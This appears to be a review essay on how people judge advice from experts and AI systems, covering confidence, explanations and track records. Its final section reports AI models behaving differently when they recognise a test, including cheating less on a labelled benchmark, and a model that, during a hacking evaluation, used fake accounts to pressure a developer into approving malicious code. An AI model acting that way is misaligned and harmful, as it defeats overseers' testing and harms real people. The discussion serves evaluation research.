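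Readers who knew little about a category judged writers by how many specific statements they made, true or false, while readers who knew more marked writers down for false ones. One writer correctly recognized Stephen King in a photograph but added that he wrote *Jurassic Park*, which is by Michael Crichton. This mistake would impress a reader who knew nothing about either novelist.

Counting details works fairly well for judging people, because someone who knows nothing about basketball usually has few names and dates to offer, and inventing them takes effort and some nerve. A language model can produce names, dates and figures on any subject equally easily, whether true or false, so the amount of detail is very weak evidence that its answer is right. The better-informed readers' method still works, but it requires knowledge that a novice lacks.

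### When confidence is informative

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Both were right about the direction equally often, but one gave more extreme probabilities than that record justified. Students tended to prefer this overconfident adviser, and in one experiment they thought that adviser had made more correct predictions. According to Wake Forest University's early announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds would rather hire the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone use the term *confidence heuristic* for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

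Believing an overconfident adviser can lose a client money. Suppose two advisers are each right three times out of four, but one claims to be 95% sure. Betting on either adviser's predictions breaks even when the client risks $3 to win $1, but a client who believes the 95% claim will risk up to $19 to win $1.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. An adviser who is 75% sure each time and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help a judge decide which answers to accept, because it never changes. A second adviser is 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates. A judge who accepts only this adviser's confident answers accepts 64% of the right ones and 17% of the wrong ones, a discernment of about 48 percentage points. If the adviser starts claiming to be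 90% sure of everything, the same judge accepts every answer and has a discernment of zero.

An adviser who profits from being believed has every reason to sound confident, unless doing so can hurt them later. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that it can. According to the British Psychological Society's description of one of the experiments, people read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

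In later work on opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have evidence of how well an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy. Young children don't seem to make this adjustment. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds considered how confident and how accurate a person was, but only adults thought less of people whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

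*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined what happens when errors stay hidden. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and were either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. In the first study, all 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong (2.23 on a five-point scale, against 2.84 for advisers who were unsure and wrong).

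The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Those who received this information free moved further towards accurate advisers than towards inaccurate ones. Those who received none moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way to an unsure adviser's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

A third group could buy the information before each photograph for one lottery ticket. On average they bought it 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure, but 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. So confidence also protects an adviser by making people less likely to check. Confidence swayed the participants who never bought the information, while those who bought it at least once were equally willing to follow confident and unsure advisers.

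For an adviser with something to gain, then, confidence is informative only if errors come to light and the adviser suffers for them. A sincere adviser's confidence can also become uninformative. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might once have shown a witness a line-up consisting only of suspects and, after the witness hesitantly picked one, said that the choice was clearly right. By the time of the trial, the witness would honestly have felt certain, and the jury would have seen only that certainty. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, Wixted and Wells conclude that a witness's confidence is informative only at the first identification, before such influences can change it.

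Some people distrust high confidence from the start. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly took high confidence in forecasts about investments, products and sports as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless a forecaster could reasonably be certain. People also saw more expertise in forecasters whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next, which is the kind of confidence that helps a judge decide which answers to rely on.

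Price and Stone's third experiment had suggested almost the opposite, that people who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. But the puzzles test whether people check their first impressions, which is different from enjoying thinking. People in general may also not read confidence so carefully. In five experiments, Woo's *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (2025) found that people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty they faced.

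The reasons for trusting a confident human mostly don't apply to a chatbot's confident tone. Users often never discover a chatbot's errors, so it tends not to lose their trust when its confidence is unwarranted. If the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, the model can come to sound more confident without becoming more accurate, much as the witness did after the officer's encouragement. Numerical confidence is more promising because developers can compare thousands of a model's stated probabilities with the correct answers, which nobody could do for a family doctor. If the probabilities prove accurate, a judge who knows this has a reason to take the model's next "90%" seriously on questions of the same kind.

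### Repeating and revising advice

An adviser who never changes their mind may be sure of the facts or committed to one answer regardless of them, while one who changes their mind may be honest or may not have known much to begin with. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, tested how 262 students at Waseda University in Tokyo reacted to both kinds of adviser.

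The students played a game about a hidden pot of balls, three-fifths of which were one colour, either red or blue. In each round, the adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and claimed to a guesser that the pot was mostly red or mostly blue. The guesser, who never saw the drawn balls, then guessed the main colour. The pot stayed the same for the whole game, so an honest adviser's evidence built up. Honest advisers earned points when the guess was right, while biased advisers earned points whenever the guesser chose a particular colour. Guessers knew how likely it was that their adviser was honest.

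Under the researchers' theory, guessers with no other evidence should always follow the advice. But when the adviser might be biased, they followed it only about 75% of the time. A change of colour cut the odds that they would follow by more than half, and each further repetition of the same colour cut the odds by about a fifth. When guessers knew for certain that the adviser was honest, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but a change of colour still did.

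Penalizing repetition was a mistake, because repeated hints of red can never make blue the better guess. A biased adviser's hints carry no information, and an honest adviser who keeps naming red probably has a red pot.

The penalty for revision is easier to defend. About 90% of the honest human advisers' hints simply matched the majority of the three balls they had just drawn, as if they had forgotten the earlier draws. Such a hint is right about 65% of the time. If an adviser like this names red three times and then blue, the odds still favour red by more than 3 to 1, so the guesser is right to ignore the change. Guessers correctly saw revision as a sign of honesty. They thought advisers were more likely to be unbiased the more often they changed the colour they named, even though each change made guessers less willing to follow them.

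Scientists usually revise a recommendation because new evidence has come in, but a chatbot may withdraw an answer merely because the user objected. If a user asks a model the same question in several fresh conversations and gets different answers, the model is probably guessing. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, because a model may repeat a mistake it learned in training every time.

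### The machine label

In some of the Waseda games, a computer program gave the hints, and guessers knew its rules, including its 10% error rate. They followed programs about six percentage points more often than people, though the estimate is imprecise. When the program was certain to be honest, neither repetition nor revision clearly reduced their trust. When it might be biased, they tolerated repetition more than they did from human advisers, but still trusted the program less after a revision.

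Kamijo and colleagues suggest that algorithmic advice could therefore help where people distrust experts, but their own figures are a reason for caution. Guessers followed biased programs about 15 points more often than biased people, but honest programs only about 3 points more often than honest people. By these estimates, guessers followed honest people about 11 points more often than biased people, but followed honest and biased programs about equally often. The groups were small, and the games with programs lasted 20 rounds while most of the others lasted 10, so the adviser's label may not account for all of these differences.

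A program can be biased by the people who write it, although it is fair to suspect it less than a person because it has no career or commission to protect. The biased programs in the experiment pushed one colour just as the biased people did, because the researchers had written them to do so. A company can likewise build its interests into an AI system, and the system's users, unlike the students, seldom get to read its rules.

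Outside the laboratory, people often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote an answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 laypeople answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and some by a language model. Physicians had judged each of the model's answers accurate or inaccurate. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers as about as trustworthy as the doctors'. They were also inclined to act on the inaccurate answers, some of which could have harmed them.

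Participants still valued having a doctor involved in delivering the advice. That preference makes sense if the doctor has checked the answer and is liable for mistakes. A patient who sees only a doctor's name on the answer usually cannot tell whether either is true.

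## Explanations and the feeling of understanding

Credentials and confidence are evidence about the adviser. A judge can also ask for an explanation and accept the answer because the explanation makes sense. People who understand an explanation can answer a question the adviser didn't mention, predict what would happen if one part were different, or find a step that doesn't follow. People who only feel that they understand may be unable to do any of this, and they usually don't notice until they try. Since few people try, most judges rely on the feeling. The feeling is therefore another cue, and its value depends on how often it accompanies right answers.

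### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices before and after trying to explain some of them. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their later ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

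The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice at once if they don't know the capital of Mongolia, but they can use a zip every day without needing to know how the slider joins the teeth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. The question "How does this work?" can mean either, and someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker probably wants to connect a phone, not learn about short-range radio.

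The early studies had at most a few dozen students each, but larger ones have found the same effect. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. What the effect means is less clear. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants, who rated how well they understood six items, tried to explain one and then rated all six again. After trying to explain a zip, people also thought they knew less about helicopters or snow. In the last two experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead. Their ratings fell too, by half as much as the explainers' in the second experiment. Some of the classic effect may therefore come from answering the same question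 twice. The rest seems to be a general loss of confidence, since people lowered their ratings for things they had not tried to explain.

That general loss of confidence can be useful because it can make people more willing to follow better-informed groups in particular. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more when told that professional economists agreed on it than when told that members of the public did. People who had not been asked to explain anything did not make this distinction. The effect appeared even when the failed explanation was about how a helicopter takes off.

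Training in a subject does not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday topics such as how wifi works. An overseer with a relevant degree could likewise overestimate their ability to explain an AI system's work in that field, especially if they have forgotten the details since graduating.

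### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

The illusion of explanatory depth concerns what people think they already know. Other researchers have given people explanations with irrelevant material added. *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) used 18 findings from psychology, including the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants read versions that also attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits, which explains nothing further.

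The 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts all preferred the good explanations. The added neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who found that it made good explanations less satisfying.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored about zero either way. In an online study with 430 people and all 18 findings, neuroscience did raise ratings among those with less expertise. The original study had found a larger increase for bad explanations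 than for good ones, but the online study did not clearly show this difference.

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. The related claim that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing has less support. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result fitted their beliefs and criticized the identical study when it didn't. On contested subjects, people's agreement with the conclusion may affect their judgment more than the neuroscience does.

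Irrelevant material lowers discernment if it helps wrong answers more than right ones. The original neuroscience experiments suggested that it might, but the replication did not confirm this. Outside the laboratory, however, advisers choose when to add irrelevant material, such as a brain scan. Those without a good reason for their answer have more to gain from adding it, since the others can simply give their reason.

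People had trouble recognizing that an explanation was empty even without added neuroscience, which may be more worrying than the effect of the neuroscience itself. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and bad ones averaged 0.20 although they explained nothing. Some people with years of experience in neuroscience or related fields gave the bad explanations two or three points.

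In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tried a similar experiment with mathematics. He recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. They rated the quality of two published studies from their abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about finding work after prison. Eriksson chose one abstract at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either context, but the abstract with it scored 4.7 points higher on average, out of 100.

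The 69 participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology showed no such preference (−1.3 points). The effect was 6.6 points among the 84 with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields, such as education. Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields. The effect was at least as strong in people who had read more than 100 research reports as in those who had read between 10 and 100. The average effect was modest, given that the difference between a person's two ratings typically varied by about 21 points.

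Nobody could have understood that equation in its new setting, so its appeal probably didn't come from a feeling of understanding. Readers probably treated it more like a credential, as a sign that the researchers had skills they themselves lacked. That may have been a sensible inference, since people who put equations in sociology papers usually know some mathematics, although anyone can copy an equation.

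Length can also make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that 322 people preferred longer explanations of psychological findings. However, other studies cited by Väth and colleagues show that length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also like explanations that include more causes or give the phenomenon an empty label. A language model can supply length, extra causes and empty labels as easily as names and dates.

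### Easy reading and the decision to stop

Easy material can persuade readers, just as difficult material can impress them. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) gave laypeople articles about science written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgments and were more willing to judge without an expert's help. Easy prose seems to make readers more willing to accept a claim they have not checked because they trust themselves more, while an equation can have the same effect by making them trust the author more.

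Writers often make a subject easier by leaving out exceptions and disagreements, so readers who find the text easy may conclude that the question is easy too. This does no harm if the claim is true, and clear writing helps people learn. But it can remove a reader's reason to ask an expert when the text has left out what the expert would have mentioned. In earlier work by Meyers and colleagues, failing to explain something had the opposite effect and made people pay more attention to economists.

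In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues that this weakness is built into how people investigate. Nobody can look into every question fully, so people need a signal that they have done enough, and they use the feeling of clarity. Real understanding produces that feeling because it lets people classify things easily, see connections and explain them to others. But a system of ideas can make all this feel easy without being true. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which make any event easy to explain, and bureaucratic metrics, which make complicated values easy to compare. Manipulators have an advantage over honest explainers because they can choose whatever is clearest without keeping to the facts. Their audience then stops investigating before it finds the flaws.

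The argument assumes that people check less once things seem clear, and that this can lead them to accept what they would otherwise have rejected. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study, partly tests both assumptions. Its 208 participants each saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could open two documents the system had relied on. In the group that saw only the verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty, 83% opened all the documents. In the groups that also saw a written explanation, 57% did so when it explained the verdict and 55% when it explained the system's uncertainty.

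People with explanations therefore looked at less of the evidence, as Nguyen would predict, but their choices were not noticeably worse. Without an explanation, participants accepted 72.8% of right verdicts and 35.5% of wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, they accepted 76.1% and 39.5%, and with an explanation of the uncertainty, 71.4% and 32.1%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, was about 37, 37 and 39 percentage points. The explanations quoted or described the parts of the documents that mattered most, so many participants may have stopped looking because they had what they needed.

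The experiment leaves open Nguyen's claim about manipulation, because it did not measure clarity and nobody wrote the explanations to mislead. It does show that stopping early can be reasonable. Clarity becomes dangerous when someone can make an explanation clear without the facts that normally come with clarity, and the person who stops would have found a flaw by continuing.

### What AI explanations change

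Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from their grades, finances and family background. For each one, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which facts had counted for or against it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

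There were only two possible answers, so whenever the AI and a participant disagreed, one of them was right. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The written text made people with no AI experience far more willing to switch, but they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience who saw the same texts switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, a gap of 14 points compared with 3 for those without experience.

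These subgroup figures are only suggestive. Just 74 people saw the written explanations, and the subgroup without AI experience was smaller still. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and compared the subgroups after seeing the data. In their statistical model, the text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, but the margin of error ran from 2 to 22. The three formats presented the same kind of information, so if the text really was more persuasive than the highlighting, its form was probably the reason.

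Many participants did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who were shown it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In all of these cases the AI's suggestion matched the participant's first choice, and across the study people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it did. Agreement therefore also led people to stop inquiring, whether or not the explanation was clear. The quick participants were right about as often as the slow ones, so they were not careless in general. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, slightly less than they would have achieved by always following the AI.

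Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence further, even though the answers were no more accurate.

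The researchers also changed the wording of the explanations so that they sounded surer when the model's internal probability for its answer was higher. People then had confidence that better matched the models' accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Explanations that let the judge check

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that AI explanations often disappoint because an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An explanation can describe the AI's reasoning faithfully and clearly without helping anyone do this. Most decisions that people want help with are hard to verify, so Fok and Weld expect few explanations of any kind to help.

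If an AI says that a maze leads to the left exit, a person has to search for a route to check the answer. If the AI also draws its route, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used tasks of this kind and found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the mazes were hard. On easy mazes, where people could find the route themselves, explanations made little difference.

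The account also fits the dropout study. Participants could learn that a student's low grades counted against them, and could check that the grades were low, but neither showed whether the student dropped out. There was therefore little reason to expect the explanations to make participants better at telling when the AI was right or wrong. The same is true of the explanations of used-car prices and the extra length of the answers in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

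In the fact-checking study, participants could verify many of the verdicts by reading the documents, and they were much better at telling right advice from wrong than participants in the dropout study. They named the evidence as a basis for their decisions in 67.8% of cases, more often than anything else. As the account predicts, explanations added little for people who already had the evidence. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much the documents helped. The tasks in the two studies also differed in many other ways.

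Whether people check an AI system's sources depends on how easy checking is, as well as whether it is possible. In earlier studies that *Show me the evidence* cites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on links to the sources. When the documents were a click away in the same window, 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. In one of the earlier experiments, listing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers even though few people opened the sources. The researchers had made sure that the sources were good, so seeing their names was informative. Outside that experiment, users who are reassured by links they haven't opened can't assume that the sources are good.

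One of Steyvers and colleagues' results does not fit Fok and Weld's account so well. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although it gave them no way to verify any answer. The new wording indicated how reliable each answer was likely to be. Fok and Weld could reply that this is a confidence signal placed inside an explanation, and that the explanation itself still did nothing. That seems fair, but then their claim that explanations help only by allowing verification applies to the reasons an explanation gives and not to everything a judge can learn from reading one.

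Whether an explanation makes an answer verifiable also depends on the judge. A novice may be able to check a route through a maze but not a proof that a mathematician could check. Even a careful judge may check the wrong thing. Confirming that a quotation appears in a document does not show that the rest of the document agrees with it, and *Show me the evidence* warns that selected or out-of-context evidence could be very persuasive. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

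An overseer who reads an AI system's explanation of a long program can test their understanding by predicting what the program will do with a new input and then running it. If the prediction is wrong, either the explanation is wrong or the overseer misunderstood it. A correct prediction is some evidence that they understood, but the program may still fail on other inputs. To learn whether the program does its job, they need to test the program itself, and those tests work equally well for someone who never read the explanation.

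## Track records and feedback

A *track record* is a set of past answers that someone has compared with ground truth. An overseer builds one by running a program on many inputs and checking the results. Goldman thought such records might be the best evidence a novice can get, since a novice can use one without following the adviser's reasoning. But a record only helps a judge who learns from it, and it may be weaker evidence than it seems.

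### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues report four experiments on whether people adjust to the quality of an AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the first four questions it was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

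In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. When the model had been right on all four earlier questions, 95% of students switched to its answer on the fifth. When it had been right on half of them, 80% switched, and when it had always been wrong, 61% did. In a survey afterwards, students in this last group rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, although most of them had just followed it. Given that record, the better option was to keep their own answer. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the judge can pick the other answer.

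The second experiment was the same except that 128 students never learned the correct answers. The model's record then made no difference. It persuaded 90% of students after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback, and made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had been right on the earlier questions, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who received no feedback, 38% did so if the model had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

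The 67% were mistaken, but their choice was reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If a participant is right 55% of the time when confident, and thinks after seeing the adviser give four right answers that the adviser is right 80% of the time, the participant has good reason to defer. When the two disagree on a two-option question and their mistakes are independent, the odds favour the adviser by (0.8 × 0.45)/(0.2 × 0.55), or about 3 to 1. An adviser with a good record can use this deference to get a wrong answer accepted.

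Feedback had a similar effect on students who had no conversation and saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. After four right messages, 25% accepted the fifth, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. Conversation mostly made the model more persuasive, whatever its record.

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either a newer model or another participant, and received feedback. The model persuaded 90% of people on the fifth question if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers couldn't benefit from a good record because they often argued badly for right answers. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model.

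When the model first disagreed with people, before it had any track record, it persuaded 83% of them, while human advisers persuaded half. Trust in the model started high, and people lost it only when they learned of its errors. The participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations, so people with more at stake might learn faster.

People also learned from feedback how often the model was wrong, but not why. Students in the first experiment thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong model had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The reason matters for predicting the next answer, because an adviser who makes honest errors will probably keep making them at about the same rate, whereas one who misleads people on purpose can choose when to do it.

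### Learning without feedback

Experiments with human advisers had given reason to expect better. Jones and colleagues discuss two in which people learned whom to trust without being told the correct answers. In the first, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), participants guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. The participants' partial knowledge took the place of feedback. Even someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can tell that an adviser who says 1450, or gives a range from 1100 to 2020, knows little about it. A choice between two answers reveals much less about the adviser's knowledge, and a fluent model can explain why an odd-looking answer is right.

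In the second, by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. That works for judges who are usually right. But Jones and colleagues had chosen the first four questions so that each participant had been right on two of them, and the adviser agreed with the participant on two. When a judge is right half the time, agreement gives no information about the adviser's accuracy. In the formula given earlier, *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), setting *a* to one half gives one half for every value of *r*, so a perfect adviser and a hopeless one would agree with the participant equally often.

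Participants did use what they knew on individual questions. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they sided with the model in 81% of disagreements on the first four questions when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, a discernment of 33 percentage points. Yet those who had resisted a model that was always wrong were no warier of it on the fifth question. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was a bad adviser.

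Without feedback, even this ability depended on how confident people were beforehand. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that someone who was 90% confident in their original answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to switch if the model was right than if it was wrong. At 50% confidence, when people felt more need for the model's help, the gap was about one point.

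An overseer who cannot judge an AI's answers directly can still test it by mixing in questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. People may ignore the result, as chess players sometimes ignore a strong adviser. The overseer would at least have an error count, but would need to know what it proves.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that an adviser answers *n* randomly chosen questions without an error. If the adviser's true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, a tester can set this probability to 5%:

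(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and the approximation works because the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 checks without an error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower.

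A short record gives little evidence of reliability. The students who trusted the model after four right answers had only a little. With four right answers and no wrong ones, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 53%. Someone who tossed a coin for each of four two-option questions would get them all right one time in 16.

If a tester finds no mistakes in 300 checks, they can be 95% confident that an adviser's error rate is below about 1%. A single mistake raises that limit to about 1.6%. Rare disasters are harder to rule out. An adviser with an error rate of 1% who answers a million questions a year gives 10,000 wrong answers. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is catastrophic, a tester needs three million checks without a catastrophe.

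The 95% figure also holds only for a single test planned in advance. If a company tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes 300 checks without an error. If the company then publishes only that version's result, the model will have a clean published record even though it is no better than the others.

### What has to stay the same

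The calculation concerns the questions that the tester sampled. Extending it to future answers requires several assumptions, including that future questions are of the same kind. If 30 of 300 medical questions were about children, a record with no errors supports an error rate below 1% overall, but only below about 10% on questions about children. The questions must also be independent, which ten rewordings of one question are not. The record is weakest as evidence about questions that nobody can answer, because it covers only questions that people can already answer.

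The tester also needs correct answers obtained independently of the adviser, as in AlphaFold's blind tests. If the people checking the adviser's answers miss half of the errors, 300 checks that find no errors support an error rate below 2%, rather than below 1%. This correction assumes that they miss errors at random, so it fails if they check with a copy of the model being tested, and more checks of that kind will not help.

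Relying on a track record also assumes that the adviser has not changed. A doctor's skill changes slowly, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their fourth experiment because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had become unavailable. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often (84% compared with 66%), and in 702 conversations it never conceded that the participant was right, which GPT-4.5 had sometimes done. Anyone who had learned to spot GPT-4.5's weak arguments would have had to learn again with GPT-5.

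### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Relying on a track record also means assuming that the adviser behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Restaurant and school inspectors face the same problem. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes two properties of AI models. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation invariance* is the extent to which its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognize every test and still have a track record that reflects its usual behaviour, as long as it didn't act differently when tested.

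Anthropic looked for signs of awareness of being tested in its model Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal states during automated audits. According to cheema, the company found that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, these choices changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect.

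Another forum writer, peralice (2026), tried to measure this directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task gave models an opportunity to cheat, and in some runs peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a model does cheat in 7% of recognizable tests and 34% of the time otherwise, a tester who runs ten times as many recognizable tests will estimate the 7% more precisely and still not discover the 34%.

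A model may also behave worse when it takes its situation for a test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model tried to attack real people outside the evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

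Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since a model could make the same judgement outside a test, where the people are real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but only improved training gives a reason to expect the same behaviour in ordinary use.

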